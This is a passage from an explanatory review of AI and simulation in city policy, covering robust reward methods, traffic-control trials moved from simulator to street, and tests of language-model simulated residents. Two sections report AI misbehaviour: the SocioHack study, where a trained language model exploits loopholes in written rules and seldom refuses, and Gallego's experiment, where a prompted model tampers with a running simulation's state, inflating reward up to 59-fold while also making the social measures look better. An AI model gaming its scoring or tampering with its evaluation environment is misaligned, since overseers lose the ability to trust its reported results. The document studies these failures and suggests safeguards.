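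$$rP - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2 - P^2)}$$

where $P$ is the gain in the proxy score. Suppose $r$ is 0.6 and $P$ is 1. If $\chi^2$ is 1.25, the true score must rise by at least 0.2. If $\chi^2$ is 2, it could fall by 0.2. Two plans with the same simulated benefit can therefore carry different risks, depending on how far they depart from familiar conditions.

Liu and colleagues compared their robust method with an older one from Laidlaw and colleagues, which penalizes departures from a familiar rule. In the traffic test, the familiar rule's true score was −1,004, the older method's was −666 and the robust method's was −750. The robust method gave up about a quarter of the older method's improvement, but under the worst possible objective it scored −268, compared with about −19,600 for the older method. In the pandemic test, the robust method scored −11.01, the familiar rule −12.01 and the older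 method −12.84. The older method was thus slightly worse than the familiar rule, although Laidlaw and colleagues had found an improvement in that environment. The discrepancy suggests that the penalty's benefits depend on details of the training.

The worst-case figures probably exaggerate the practical advantage, because a mathematically possible objective can attach enormous penalties to rare situations that no resident would care about. Liu and colleagues also tried a less extreme version, which assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known components, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. It scored −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic. But its worst-case score changed from a gain to a loss in both environments when they evaluated it on components they had left out of training. A planner who forgot to include waiting time on the ramp among the components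 would have this problem.

Someone also has to choose $r$, the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in traffic, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a better true score than the familiar rule. They chose 0.3 from the worst-case score, without looking at the true one, so a city could in principle do the same. But most of the nine values gave a worse true score than the familiar rule, even though the method is meant to protect against a wrong assumption.

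### Loopholes in written rules

The experiments so far trained small networks to control cars or restrictions. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a language model would learn to exploit written rules. Its test set, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated systems of rules in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell those systems in fictional worlds.

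A language model reads the rules and scoring criteria, then writes a plan, without being told to look for loopholes. A second language model identifies the plan's actions, applies a fixed description of their effects and calculates a score. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of plan more likely. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the program adds a rule to close it, and the search continues.

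The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes in the real regulations, and 91% of the strategies it found matched one that the authorities had closed. The untrained model found 54% of the loopholes when it generated the same number of plans, so it already had much of the ability. The model may also have read about some of these cases in its original training data, a concern that the invented rules help to address. About a third of the distinct strategies found under those rules matched no planted loophole, but these could be either new loopholes or plans that wouldn't work.

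SocioHack mainly shows exploitation of a wrong objective, because the written rules don't fully capture what the people who wrote them wanted. Wrong dynamics could also have contributed, since a language model runs the simulation, so the team ran two checks. Human reviewers accepted 90% of a sample of the simulator's decisions about which actions a plan contained. The trained model also couldn't reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which is some evidence that it hadn't learned the simulator's quirks. However, training can favour a quirk even if the model can't identify it when asked.

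Existing safeguards helped only a little. Language models often refuse openly harmful requests, but they rarely refused here because the task looked like an ordinary request to maximize a score. New rules written by language models often closed the obvious version of a loophole but left the underlying weakness in place.

This kind of search could be useful before a council adopts a policy. An AI system could look for loopholes in a draft zoning code, just as the AI Economist's simulated high earners found a way to avoid tax. Lawyers and planners would still have to judge whether each possible loophole would work in reality.

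### Changing the simulation itself

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control ten agents in two simple games about sharing resources. In one, the agents collect apples, which grow back only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. After each attempt, each model received the results and revised its program.

Gallego found no evidence of exploitation in the ordinary runs, and the language model wrote better programs when it saw more measures of social outcomes. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the average reward, its programs scored 1.79 for efficiency and 0.13 for equality in the river game. The scores rose to 2.75 and 0.54 when it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Gallego's explanation is that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same average reward, and the extra measures show which mistake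 the program is making. This is modest evidence, from three runs of each version, that a planning AI should see the side effects of its proposals along with the main score.

Gallego then prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the system. Its programs had direct access to the running simulation, and the model found five ways to tamper with the simulation's state. The attacks raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social measures. Because Gallego asked for attacks, the experiment shows that the model could tamper with the simulation, but not that it would do so unprompted.

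The improvement in the social measures is the most worrying result for policy tests. The main score and the social measures all come from the same simulation, so tampering with its state can make them all look better together. A fraudulent gain in the main score may therefore not show up as a loss in equality or some other measure, and limits on side effects would then give a false sense of security. It would be safer to give the AI's program only a copy of the information it needs and run the simulation separately.

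## Traffic-control trials that moved from simulator to street

If a control rule relies on a simulator's errors, it should do worse outside that simulator. Traffic researchers have tested for this by training rules in one simulator and then moving them to a second simulator, a scale model or a working highway. Some papers call the second setting "the real world" even when it is another simulator. A second simulator can show whether a rule still works when the simulated drivers behave differently, but testing it with real drivers requires a real road.

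### One junction in Lemgo

Müller and Sabatelli (2023) used the SUMO simulator to train a control rule for the signals at a junction in Lemgo, Germany, with four streets and four pedestrian crossings. Their paper, *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, describes how a simulated junction can differ from a real one. Modellers often take road layouts from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map that can put a stop line in the wrong place. Traffic counts go out of date when a school or business opens. Real drivers also leave different gaps and accelerate differently from simulated ones, which changes how many cars get through on each green light.

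Detectors make mistakes too. A camera image from Lemgo on a rainy night shows a vehicle that the detection system missed. A rule trained only on perfect counts could leave that driver at a red light, because its data would show an empty lane. In *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to using learned signal control, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) add that wire loops in the road are accurate but wear out. Neighbouring signals also need to share data to coordinate, and agencies report that weak connections lose or delay it. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds, so data that arrives even slightly late can show a group of cars in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues also cite a survey of 160 papers on learned signal control, only one of which accounted for pedestrians.

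Müller and Sabatelli included pedestrians. They tested their rules in VISSIM, a commercial simulator with a more accurate layout of the junction and a different model of driving. They trained one rule in the ordinary way and another while randomly varying the drivers, traffic volume and detector errors, so that it couldn't depend on one exact version of the junction. This second method, called domain randomization, cut the average queue in VISSIM from 13.7 to 10.0 metres and left pedestrians' waits almost unchanged.

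A third rule, trained to adapt quickly to new conditions, reduced queues to 9.4 metres and more than halved the waiting time for vehicles. But pedestrians waited 42% longer, an increase from 3.5 to 4.9 seconds. Few people would mind such a small increase, but a test that measured only cars would have missed it.

The team then trained the third rule further in VISSIM, using scores calculated from imperfect detector readings, as they would be on a street. In one of three tests, the extra training made the overall result worse. Letting a rule keep learning after installation therefore won't necessarily correct the simulator's errors, because the scores it learns from may also be wrong.

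### Making one simulator respond like another

Grounded action transformation, a method from robotics, tries to correct a simulator's responses without rewriting the simulator. Da, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*, applied it to a single junction. They trained a rule in CityFlow, a fast traffic simulator, and used SUMO as "reality", with slower vehicles to imitate trucks, rain or snow. The method works as follows:

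1. Train a control rule in CityFlow.
2. Run it in SUMO and record the traffic before each decision, the signal phase it chose and the traffic that followed.
3. Use these records to train a forward model, which predicts what a given choice would lead to in SUMO.
4. Use records from CityFlow to train an inverse model, which finds the choice that would produce the same result in CityFlow.
5. Continue training in CityFlow, but replace each of the rule's choices with the one from the inverse model.

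In symbols, the replacement is

$$\hat{a} = h(s, f(s, a))$$

where $s$ is the current traffic, $a$ is the rule's choice, $f$ is the forward model and $h$ is the inverse model. Suppose the rule turns a light green, but on an icy road hardly any cars would get moving before the next decision. The closest match in CityFlow might be to keep the light red. The program therefore keeps it red, and the rule learns that a brief green achieves very little on ice.

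The two models can be wrong, especially about situations that were rare in their training data. Da and colleagues therefore skip the replacement when the estimated uncertainty is higher than its recent average. In the test with lightly loaded trucks, moving the rule to SUMO without any correction added 47.7 seconds to the average trip. The basic method reduced this increase to 44.9 seconds, and the version with the uncertainty check reduced it to 33.5. With a badly chosen fixed threshold, the increase was 68.6 seconds, which was worse than with no correction.

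*Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several junctions, with each junction's models taking account of its neighbours. The program chooses each replacement as if the neighbouring signals will carry out their planned actions, but it may be replacing those too. The team therefore made replacements at only some junctions at a time, either in a fixed pattern or at random.

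The table shows average travel times in seconds from both studies, using the random version for the 2025 tests. The last column is the share of the increase that the method removed.

| Test | CityFlow | SUMO, no correction | SUMO, corrected | Increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 junction, light trucks | 111 | 159 | 145 | 30% |
| 1 junction, heavy trucks | 111 | 177 | 165 | 19% |
| 1 junction, rain | 111 | 206 | 183 | 24% |
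| 1 junction, snow | 111 | 332 | 284 | 22% |
| 3 junctions, rain | 121 | 310 | 263 | 25% |
| 3 junctions, snow | 121 | 473 | 456 | 5% |
| 16 junctions, rain | 327 | 486 | 467 | 12% |
| 16 junctions, snow | 327 | 593 | 566 | 10% |

Some of the increase came from the cars' slower acceleration on snow. In the 2023 snow test, a car took 28 seconds to reach 50 km/h, compared with about 5 normally, so trips would have been slower even with perfect signals. A rule trained directly in the snowy version of SUMO would have shown how much of the increase was avoidable, but the comparisons don't include one.

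The 2025 results also somewhat overstate the method's performance. In each training run, Turnau and colleagues picked the stage of training with the shortest travel time in SUMO, which stood in for reality. A city could make that choice only by testing the different stages on its own streets. Both studies show that the method can partly correct for differences between two simulators, but neither tested it with human drivers.

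Scale models come a little closer to real streets than simulators do, because they have physical cameras and wheels, but they have no real travelers. Duckietown's *Reproducible Sim-to-Real Traffic Signal Control Environment* describes a miniature road network, 14 feet on each side, with small robot cars, cameras and actual signal controllers. Its builders have tested only conventional rules so far and plan to add learned ones. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an earlier scale-model experiment in which researchers transferred learned driving rules from simulation. Adding random noise during training cut travel time at a miniature roundabout by 5%.

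### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, a group of universities worked with Nissan and Tennessee's transport department to test whether automated driving could reduce stop-and-go waves in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24. These waves form when drivers brake and those behind them brake in turn. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, call it the largest field test, as of 2023, of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic. According to Roads & Bridges' *I-24 Traffic Experiment Utilizes Technology to Study Traffic Jams*, 150 drivers spent 2,500 hours in 100 Nissan Rogues during the week-long test. The researchers expected these cars to make up only 1% to 3% of the traffic.

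Only part of the system used reinforcement learning. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a learned control rule for this highway, trained on recordings of real traffic movements. But *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* explains that a central program also sent the cars target speeds based on live traffic data. The design let each car's controller follow a learned rule, follow a hand-written rule, or repeatedly calculate the best next move.

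The researchers used roadside cameras to reconstruct vehicles' paths and measure how much their speeds varied. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's findings, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. That is encouraging, but the figure combines the effects of the learned rule and the central program. The trial also lasted only five days, and traffic varies from day to day.

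Claims from the week of the trial deserve less weight because the team still had months of data analysis ahead. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) said that one car could influence up to 20 others, while project leaders told Roads & Bridges that it could improve traffic flow for 100.

An earlier experiment gives clearer evidence of cause and effect, though in a much simpler setting. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes one automated car and 20 others driving around a ring. The automated car smoothed out the stop-and-go wave, and the wave returned when a human took over. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but a ring has no trucks, ramps or lane changes.

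### Learned speed limits on the same highway

Since March 8, 2024, a learned rule has set variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24, using 67 overhead gantries. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, report that it made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. For traffic signals, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed a learned controller, and Müller and Sabatelli repeated this in 2023, but both statements are now old.

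The team trained the rule with eight simulated gantries, assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. They then tested it on a larger simulated highway and ran it on live data without letting it control anything. In their 2024 paper, they found that simulated traffic data differed more from real data than one real day differed from another, so the rule had to work in conditions its simulator hadn't fully matched.

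The rule could, however, choose only five speed limits, from 30 to 70 mph, and the limit couldn't drop by more than 10 mph from one gantry to the next. Posted limits also had to stay close to the actual speed of traffic so that drivers would understand them. On westbound gantries with the standard 70 mph maximum, the safety checks left 98% of the rule's decisions unchanged. On the eastbound side at peak times, when the decisions matter most, the figure was 86.5%. These percentages measure how often the rule's choices were acceptable to the highway agency, not whether they helped drivers.

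The best comparison covers warnings on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Zhang and colleagues ran the highway's older, hand-written rule in the background on the same sensor data. When traffic ahead fell below 30 mph, the learned rule had posted a 30 mph limit in time in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the older rule. False warnings were about equally rare. This is good evidence that the learned rule gives better warnings, though it doesn't show whether drivers slowed down.

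The team calculated these figures from the highway's high-resolution cameras. When they used the radar data that the rule relies on, the rule's success rate appeared to be 98.0%. A city that judges an AI system by the system's own sensors could overestimate its performance in the same way. When the team fed the rule camera data instead of radar readings averaged over 90 seconds, its success rate rose to 94.0%, and almost half of the missed warnings disappeared.

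The evidence on crashes is much weaker. Variable speed limits began on this highway in June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues compared the following year with the year before:

| Crashes per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| When limits were reduced, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which appears to combine the 14% fall in the first row with the 12% rise in the second. The total barely changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The signs can prevent crashes only when they show a reduced limit, so the first row is more relevant, and the fall there may be real. But the learned rule set the limits for only about the last three and a half months of the year, so most of the "after" data come from the older rule. Variable limits can also work without AI. Zhang and colleagues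 cite a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes after variable limits were introduced.

Neither the evaluation nor the safety checks cover traffic on parallel roads. If the system shifted delay elsewhere, as the learned rule did in the highway-merge experiment, these results wouldn't show it.

The speed limits also don't show whether learned rules can run traffic signals, which must deal with pedestrians and conflicting streams of cars. The term "AI-timed signals" can include systems that don't use reinforcement learning, such as SURTRAC, a deployed system discussed by Chen and colleagues that adjusts signals to live traffic. Shorter journey times under such a system would be evidence that adaptive signals work, but not that learned rules transfer from simulator to street. The signal experiments in Lemgo, CityFlow and Duckietown don't provide that evidence either, because none of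 them used a learned rule to control a public junction.

### Why zoning and taxes are harder

The speed-limit system gets new data every 30 seconds, so even if its simulator was wrong about how a traffic jam spreads, its next decision starts from the real jam. Its engineers can also correct it, and had put out 16 software releases by December 2024. A zoning rule that allows towers near a station can't be corrected this way, because its effects on rents may take a decade to appear and the towers will still be there if the forecast was wrong.

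Traffic trials are also easy to repeat. A city could alternate daily between two signal plans and have 50 days of data on each after 100 days. If it rezones a district, it gets a single result, mixed up with the effects of interest rates and everything else that changed over the same years.

Taxes are easier to reverse than buildings, but a short trial can still be misleading. A one-month trial would miss the tax avoidance in the AI Economist, which took place over several years. People may also respond differently to a tax they know is temporary, as in Lucas's example of the rebate.

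If smoother traffic encourages people to drive more or move farther from work, the road may fill up again over several years. A five-day trial can measure braking and fuel use, but it is too short to detect slow side effects of traffic control like this one.

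## Tests of simulated residents built from language models

When a city has little chance to try out a policy on real streets, it has to rely more on its simulator's model of how people will react. Language-model agents are the newest attempt to improve that model. *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (2025) argues that older agents, which follow rules, equations or trained formulas, leave out much of how people think, and that this limits how well they can stand in for people in a social experiment. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text in which people explain why they moved house, gave up a car or ignored a rule, so it might be able to predict responses to a policy that nobody has tried. There are now many such agents, but very few tests of whether they can make these predictions.

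### How the agents make decisions

Each agent starts with a persona, a short description of an invented resident with details such as age, job, income and attitude to risk. The program adds the current situation, including any new policy, and prompts a language model to predict what this person would do. More elaborate agents also keep a record of past days and have simulated needs, such as food or company, that grow until the agent acts on them.

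*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator with more than 10,000 such agents. The language model plans each agent's day and, for each trip, chooses a type of place and how far to look. An ordinary formula then picks the place, as Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, explain. It gives each candidate a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{\rho_k}{d_i^2}$$

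where $d_i$ is the distance to place $i$ and $\rho_k$ is the density of places at roughly that distance. If the densities are equal, an agent is nine times as likely to choose a café 1 km away as one 3 km away. The language model decides to go out for coffee, but a formula much like those in older models decides where.

The agents' answers may also need converting into the units of the city's data. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, a January 2026 paper by three researchers at the consultancy PwC, does this with

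$$\hat{y}_k = \text{clip}(\alpha_k \bar{p}_k + \beta_k,\ y_{min},\ y_{max})$$

Here $\bar{p}_k$ is the agents' average probability of doing activity $k$, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted change in that activity compared with normal. The team fits $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ to past data, and "clip" replaces any prediction outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. For example, if $\alpha_k$ is 100 and $\beta_k$ is −80, an average probability of 0.5 gives a prediction of 30% below normal.

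### Ten personas for a whole country

The PwC team tested this method on data from the United Arab Emirates during the COVID-19 pandemic. It created ten personas, one Emirati and nine expatriates. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite each persona, the date and an index from 0 to 100 of how strict the government's rules were, and the model returned probabilities for six kinds of behaviour. The team calibrated the conversion of these probabilities into predictions using Google's data on people's movements from April 2020 to March 2021. It then tested the predictions on ten dates in a period that began in October 2021.

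The team compared this "social digital twin" with gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees. The statistical model used the strictness index for the current day and up to four weeks earlier. The table shows each method's root-mean-square error in percentage points. This measures the typical size of an error and gives extra weight to large ones.

| Where people spent time | Statistical model | Digital twin | Twin's error compared with the statistical model's |
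|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.45 | 7.55 | 89% lower |
| Shops and recreation | 23.17 | 14.42 | 38% lower |
| Parks | 28.05 | 18.91 | 33% lower |
| Transit stations | 38.72 | 52.55 | 36% higher |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.31 | 45.67 | 61% higher |
| Home | 6.13 | 15.41 | 151% higher |
| Average | 32.47 | 25.75 | 20.7% lower |

The twin's lower average error comes entirely from workplaces. Without them, its average error is 29.4 points, 18% higher than the statistical model's 24.9. The statistical model's error on workplaces is also suspiciously large, because by late 2021 a prediction that visits were normal would probably have been off by much less than 70 points. A better statistical model might have removed the twin's advantage.

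The team suggests that the language model did well on activities people decide about in response to rules, and badly on those driven by routine. That is plausible, but each error was calculated from only ten dates, and the team didn't repeat the test with other personas or language models. With ten personas, changing one persona's probability of going to work from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the average by 8 percentage points. The largest error was for transit, a particular concern for anyone using such a twin to predict whether a toll would overcrowd the buses.

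Without calibration, the twin's average error tripled to 78.3 points. Part of that increase arose because a probability of 0.5 and a 30% fall in visits aren't on the same scale. Still, the team needed a year of data on people's behavior under pandemic rules to find the right conversion. The paper proposes using the same method for congestion charges, but a city planning its first toll has no comparable data.

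The language model may also have had an unfair advantage. The test dates came after the calibration data, but Gemini 2.0 is a much later model, and its training text probably included many accounts of how the pandemic unfolded. The prompts included the date. The training text would contain no such accounts of a policy that a city hasn't adopted yet.

### Stricter rules and greater compliance

The PwC team also checked how the twin responded to rules that were never in force. On 15 April 2020, the strictness index was 90 and the twin predicted that 93% of people would stay at home. The prediction fell to 73% when the team lowered the index to 60, and rose to 95% when they raised it to 100. The team concluded that the twin responded sensibly, because stricter rules led to more compliance and the effect levelled off near the top of the index.

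Almost any model would pass this check. A twin would pass whether it predicted 92% or 20% at an index of 60, although the two predictions have very different implications for whether a government should relax its rules. The levelling-off is almost inevitable, because a figure of 93% can rise by only 7 percentage points. The date is also within the calibration period, so even the result for the actual rules isn't a new prediction. The paper acknowledges that such checks show only that behaviour is plausible and don't identify causal effects.

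A check like this could even lead a tester to reject a correct model. In the simulation of Bologna, a charge for driving increased peak traffic when drivers could change their departure times. A tester who assumed that charges always reduce traffic might have treated the increase as a bug. Many harmful side effects seem implausible before they happen, so testers who accept only expected responses could miss them.

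A much more informative test would be to predict the effect of a real rule change in a region or period left out of the calibration, then compare the size of the predicted change with what happened. The Emirates changed its rules many times during the pandemic, but the team reported errors only for the level of activity on each date.

### How researchers judge their agents

Researchers in this field often check whether their simulations seem plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. In 22 of them, the only main form of validation was subjective, and 15 used no other kind. Some researchers asked experts or online workers whether the agents seemed believable, and others used another language model to judge this. Many pointed out that the simulation reproduced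 a familiar pattern, such as people forming groups with others who agree with them.

The review argues that even comparisons with real data often measure the wrong thing. Researchers usually simulate social media to learn how a platform change would affect users, but many validate the simulation by checking whether the agents' posts read like real ones. Agents could write realistic posts and still react to a new recommendation system in ways that people wouldn't. PolicySim at least trains its agents on data from real platforms. In a city simulation, similarly, an agent that describes its commute convincingly may be no better at predicting who will pay a toll.

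Zhao and colleagues found in their review that papers often make a related mistake, using evidence that individual agents work properly to support claims about how the whole simulated society behaves. But small errors in individual decisions can add up. If every simulated commuter is slightly too willing to leave early, each one will look reasonable, but the simulation will put the traffic jam at the wrong time.

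Larooij and Törnberg also report that most of the studies relied on a single run and that none did the sensitivity analysis needed to show which assumptions mattered. Language-model agents make both problems worse, because they cost more to run than simple agents and can give different answers to the same question. The review covers papers found by March 2025, so practice may have improved since. Some of the newer studies below compare their agents with detailed records of real behaviour.

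### One persona in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulation results depend on details that shouldn't matter. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none.

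The researchers told each agent that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximize its score. They wrote this description as ordinary prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times, with ten rounds per run. When two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the prose. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.

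A two-player game is much simpler than a city, but the result is worrying for anyone testing policies. Suppose that, in a simulation, a toll leads 10% of drivers to take the bus when their personas are written in prose and 30% when they are written as lists. The format would then matter more than many of the differences between tolls that a council might want to compare. The simulated referendum in Chicago had a similar weakness, since the winning sales tax depended partly on which company's language model was used to simulate the voters.

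Changing how the program presented the history of the game had a smaller effect, usually moving cooperation by less than 10 points. Because researchers can't tell in advance which details matter, Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS. One part covers the design of the simulation, including the language model, what the agents remember, who interacts with whom and how many agents there are. The other covers different ways of presenting the same information, such as its format, wording and order.

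To use the checklist, researchers state the claim they want to make, vary the details most likely to affect it and report whether it still holds. Ye and colleagues expect the most thorough checks for claims about policy, because officials may mistake a simulated effect for a reliable forecast. For the toll, a tester could repeat the simulation with several persona formats and language models, then report the full range of results.

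Ye and colleagues accept the objection that every scientific method is sensitive to the researcher's choices, but reply that other fields have routine ways to check for this. A more serious limitation is that a stable result can still be wrong. DeepSeek's agents were consistent across formats, but that doesn't show that people would cooperate at the same rate. Different language models are also trained on much of the same text, so several of them could make the same error in predicting how drivers respond to prices.

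### Comparisons with real journeys

Santos and colleagues tested AgentSociety and its extension CitySim against the movements of about 500 real residents in each of Greater Paris and Shanghai. Both simulators reproduced some general patterns, such as many short trips and few long ones. The details were much less accurate, as the results for Shanghai show. Each error is the average amount by which the simulated values would have to shift to match the real distribution.

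| Error in Shanghai | AgentSociety | CitySim | Second sample of real residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of trips | 8.73 km | 3.97 km | 0.48 km |
| Duration of trips | 9.3 minutes | 19.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Time spent in one place | 4.8 hours | 36.4 hours | 0.3 hours |

The last column compares two separate groups of 500 real people, which shows how much difference to expect from chance. The simulators' errors were many times larger. In Greater Paris, AgentSociety's agents tended to visit the right areas, but the simulated busiest time in an area was often wrong by 3 to 12 hours. A simulator with errors that large couldn't test a toll that applies only at rush hour.

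Some of the errors came from ordinary programming mistakes. AgentSociety could send a hungry agent anywhere on the map, including distant places unrelated to food. Santos and colleagues fixed this problem in their version of CitySim, which they had to rebuild from published descriptions because its code isn't public. The original CitySim may perform differently, and so might either system with a stronger language model than the one they used, Qwen-2.5-32B.

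The best positive evidence comes from a newer system by CitySim's developers at Woven by Toyota. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) simulated 3,000 residents of the Tokyo area. The researchers noticed that language-model agents tend to behave like the model's general idea of people rather than the residents of a particular city. To correct this, their system adds short instructions to the agents' prompts, such as to prefer nearby places or walk more. It first uses 500 agents to search for instructions that bring the simulated population closer to real statistics. It then gives each remaining agent the instructions of the most similar agent among the 500.

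The instructions made the simulated residents behave much more like real ones. On a measure where zero means a perfect match, the difference between simulated and real time use fell from 0.066 without the instructions to 0.0016 with them, and the difference for means of transport fell from 0.058 to 0.0021. CityReal also reproduced the morning and evening peaks in travel, and its map of crowds in Tokyo's Shibuya district resembled one based on smartphone locations.

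These comparisons show that language-model agents can reproduce normal city life much better than the earlier tests suggested. But the first two comparisons measure how well the system matched the statistics used to calibrate it. Like the two invented toll models that fitted the same traffic counts, agents that match those statistics could still respond wrongly to a change.

Bougie and colleagues also gave their agents a well-being questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 1,200 people in Japan. On a scale from 0 to 1, CityReal scored 0.43, compared with 0.38 for CitySim and 0.29 for AgentSociety. A gradient-boosting model trained on real activity and location data, a much simpler method, scored 0.45. The gap between it and CityReal is within the variation between runs, so the two did about equally well.

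The closest CityReal came to a policy test was simulating a change in the weather. When it rained, the simulated residents moved from parks and pavements to indoor places and their homes, while commuting stayed fairly stable. Bougie and colleagues didn't compare this with real rainy days, which are common in Tokyo. That comparison would have been a useful first test of whether the agents respond correctly to a change.

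### Agreement with known experiments

*AgentSociety* describes simulations of a universal basic income and a hurricane, among others, and reports that the results agree with those of real-world experiments. Such agreement is more relevant to policy than a match with daily routines, because it involves people responding to something new.

Larooij and Törnberg warn that a language model can repeat events from its training text while researchers think the agents' interactions are producing them. For example, economists have written about New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage increase for decades, so a simulation that reproduced its effects would be weak evidence that the agents could predict the effects of the next increase. Researchers could avoid this problem by recording a forecast before a policy takes effect, or by testing against results published after the model's training ended.

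Simulated residents need to match real people in the size of an effect as well as its direction. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which early votes on a comment influenced later ones, as they do among people, but more strongly. If simulated drivers also followed others too much, the model could exaggerate how quickly a new travel habit would spread.

*PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems tasks such as setting up a policy simulation and analysing the results, and compares their work with experts' solutions. It doesn't test whether forecasts match what happened. The best system had a "coverage rate" of 24.5% on the 20 most realistic tasks. That figure measures how closely the wording matches the expert's, so a correct answer in different words could score badly. The tests also used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old models. For both reasons,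 the low score is weak evidence of what today's AI can do.

### A whole city in lookup tables

Simulating a large population with language-model agents is expensive. Bougie and colleagues put the cost of CityReal at $6.76 per 1,000 agents per simulated day. At that price, simulating the 8.24 million residents in the New York toll study would cost about $56,000 per simulated day, and the tester would need many simulated days and repeated runs.

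*GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) simulates 196,608 residents of Higashihiroshima, Japan, with far fewer requests to a language model than asking it for every decision would take. If 200,000 agents each requested a decision every 15 minutes, one simulated day would require 19.2 million requests. The researchers instead asked a model in advance how different types of resident would rate a fixed list of activities, and stored the ratings in tables. During the simulation, each agent looks up the ratings for its type and chooses an activity at random, with higher-rated activities more likely.

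This makes large simulations practical but gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive. An agent choosing from a fixed list can't respond in an unexpected way. A new policy may also create situations that aren't in the tables, and the researchers would then have to query the language model again or use a more general answer.

The simulated population matched the census closely, but its commutes were less accurate. The median simulated commute was 10.1 km, compared with 5.0 km in mobile-phone data, although the longest commutes were about right. Simulated drivers also took the shortest route regardless of traffic, so the model couldn't show whether a toll would push congestion onto other streets.

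In another test, Li and colleagues issued a warning at 15:00 to 1,000 simulated residents. All of them were at home at 15:00, 16:00 and 18:00. Real people would need time to travel, and some would ignore the warning or go to collect their children. A rule sent all the simulated residents home, so the test doesn't show whether language models can predict behaviour in an emergency. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave calibrated forecasts of traffic, evacuations and policies to future work.

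### Using agents to suggest side effects

In October 2026, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 74 studies in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. They consider precise forecasts of a policy's impact "methodologically unsupported" when the agents are ordinary language models without further constraints. They see more value in using such agents for games, public consultations and exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with ideas to test.

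Exploratory simulations could help a city look for side effects. If simulated parents objected to a parking charge because the walk to school feels unsafe, planners could ask real parents and count the cars outside the school. The idea would be worth checking even if the agents couldn't predict how many parents would object. For such uses, Taillandier and colleagues want the main pattern to hold with new random seeds, reworded prompts and a different language model, and they want it to be one that evidence could disprove.

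For research into causes, Taillandier and colleagues recommend placing language models inside conventional simulations with explicit rules. A city could use a language model to decide whether each agent travels, and MATSim to calculate the resulting traffic. This would prevent impossible journeys, but Taillandier and colleagues warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulation of the surroundings makes untested behaviour look more credible than it is. If the language model puts 5,000 extra cars on the road when the correct number is 2,000, the simulated queues will be wrong even if the road network has been carefully validated.

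## Transport forecasts compared with what happened

A simulator has to predict what real people will do, however realistic its simulated people seem. The most direct check is to save a forecast and compare it with traffic counts after the project opens. Few agencies archive their forecasts, but researchers have collected enough of them to judge road models on a large scale.

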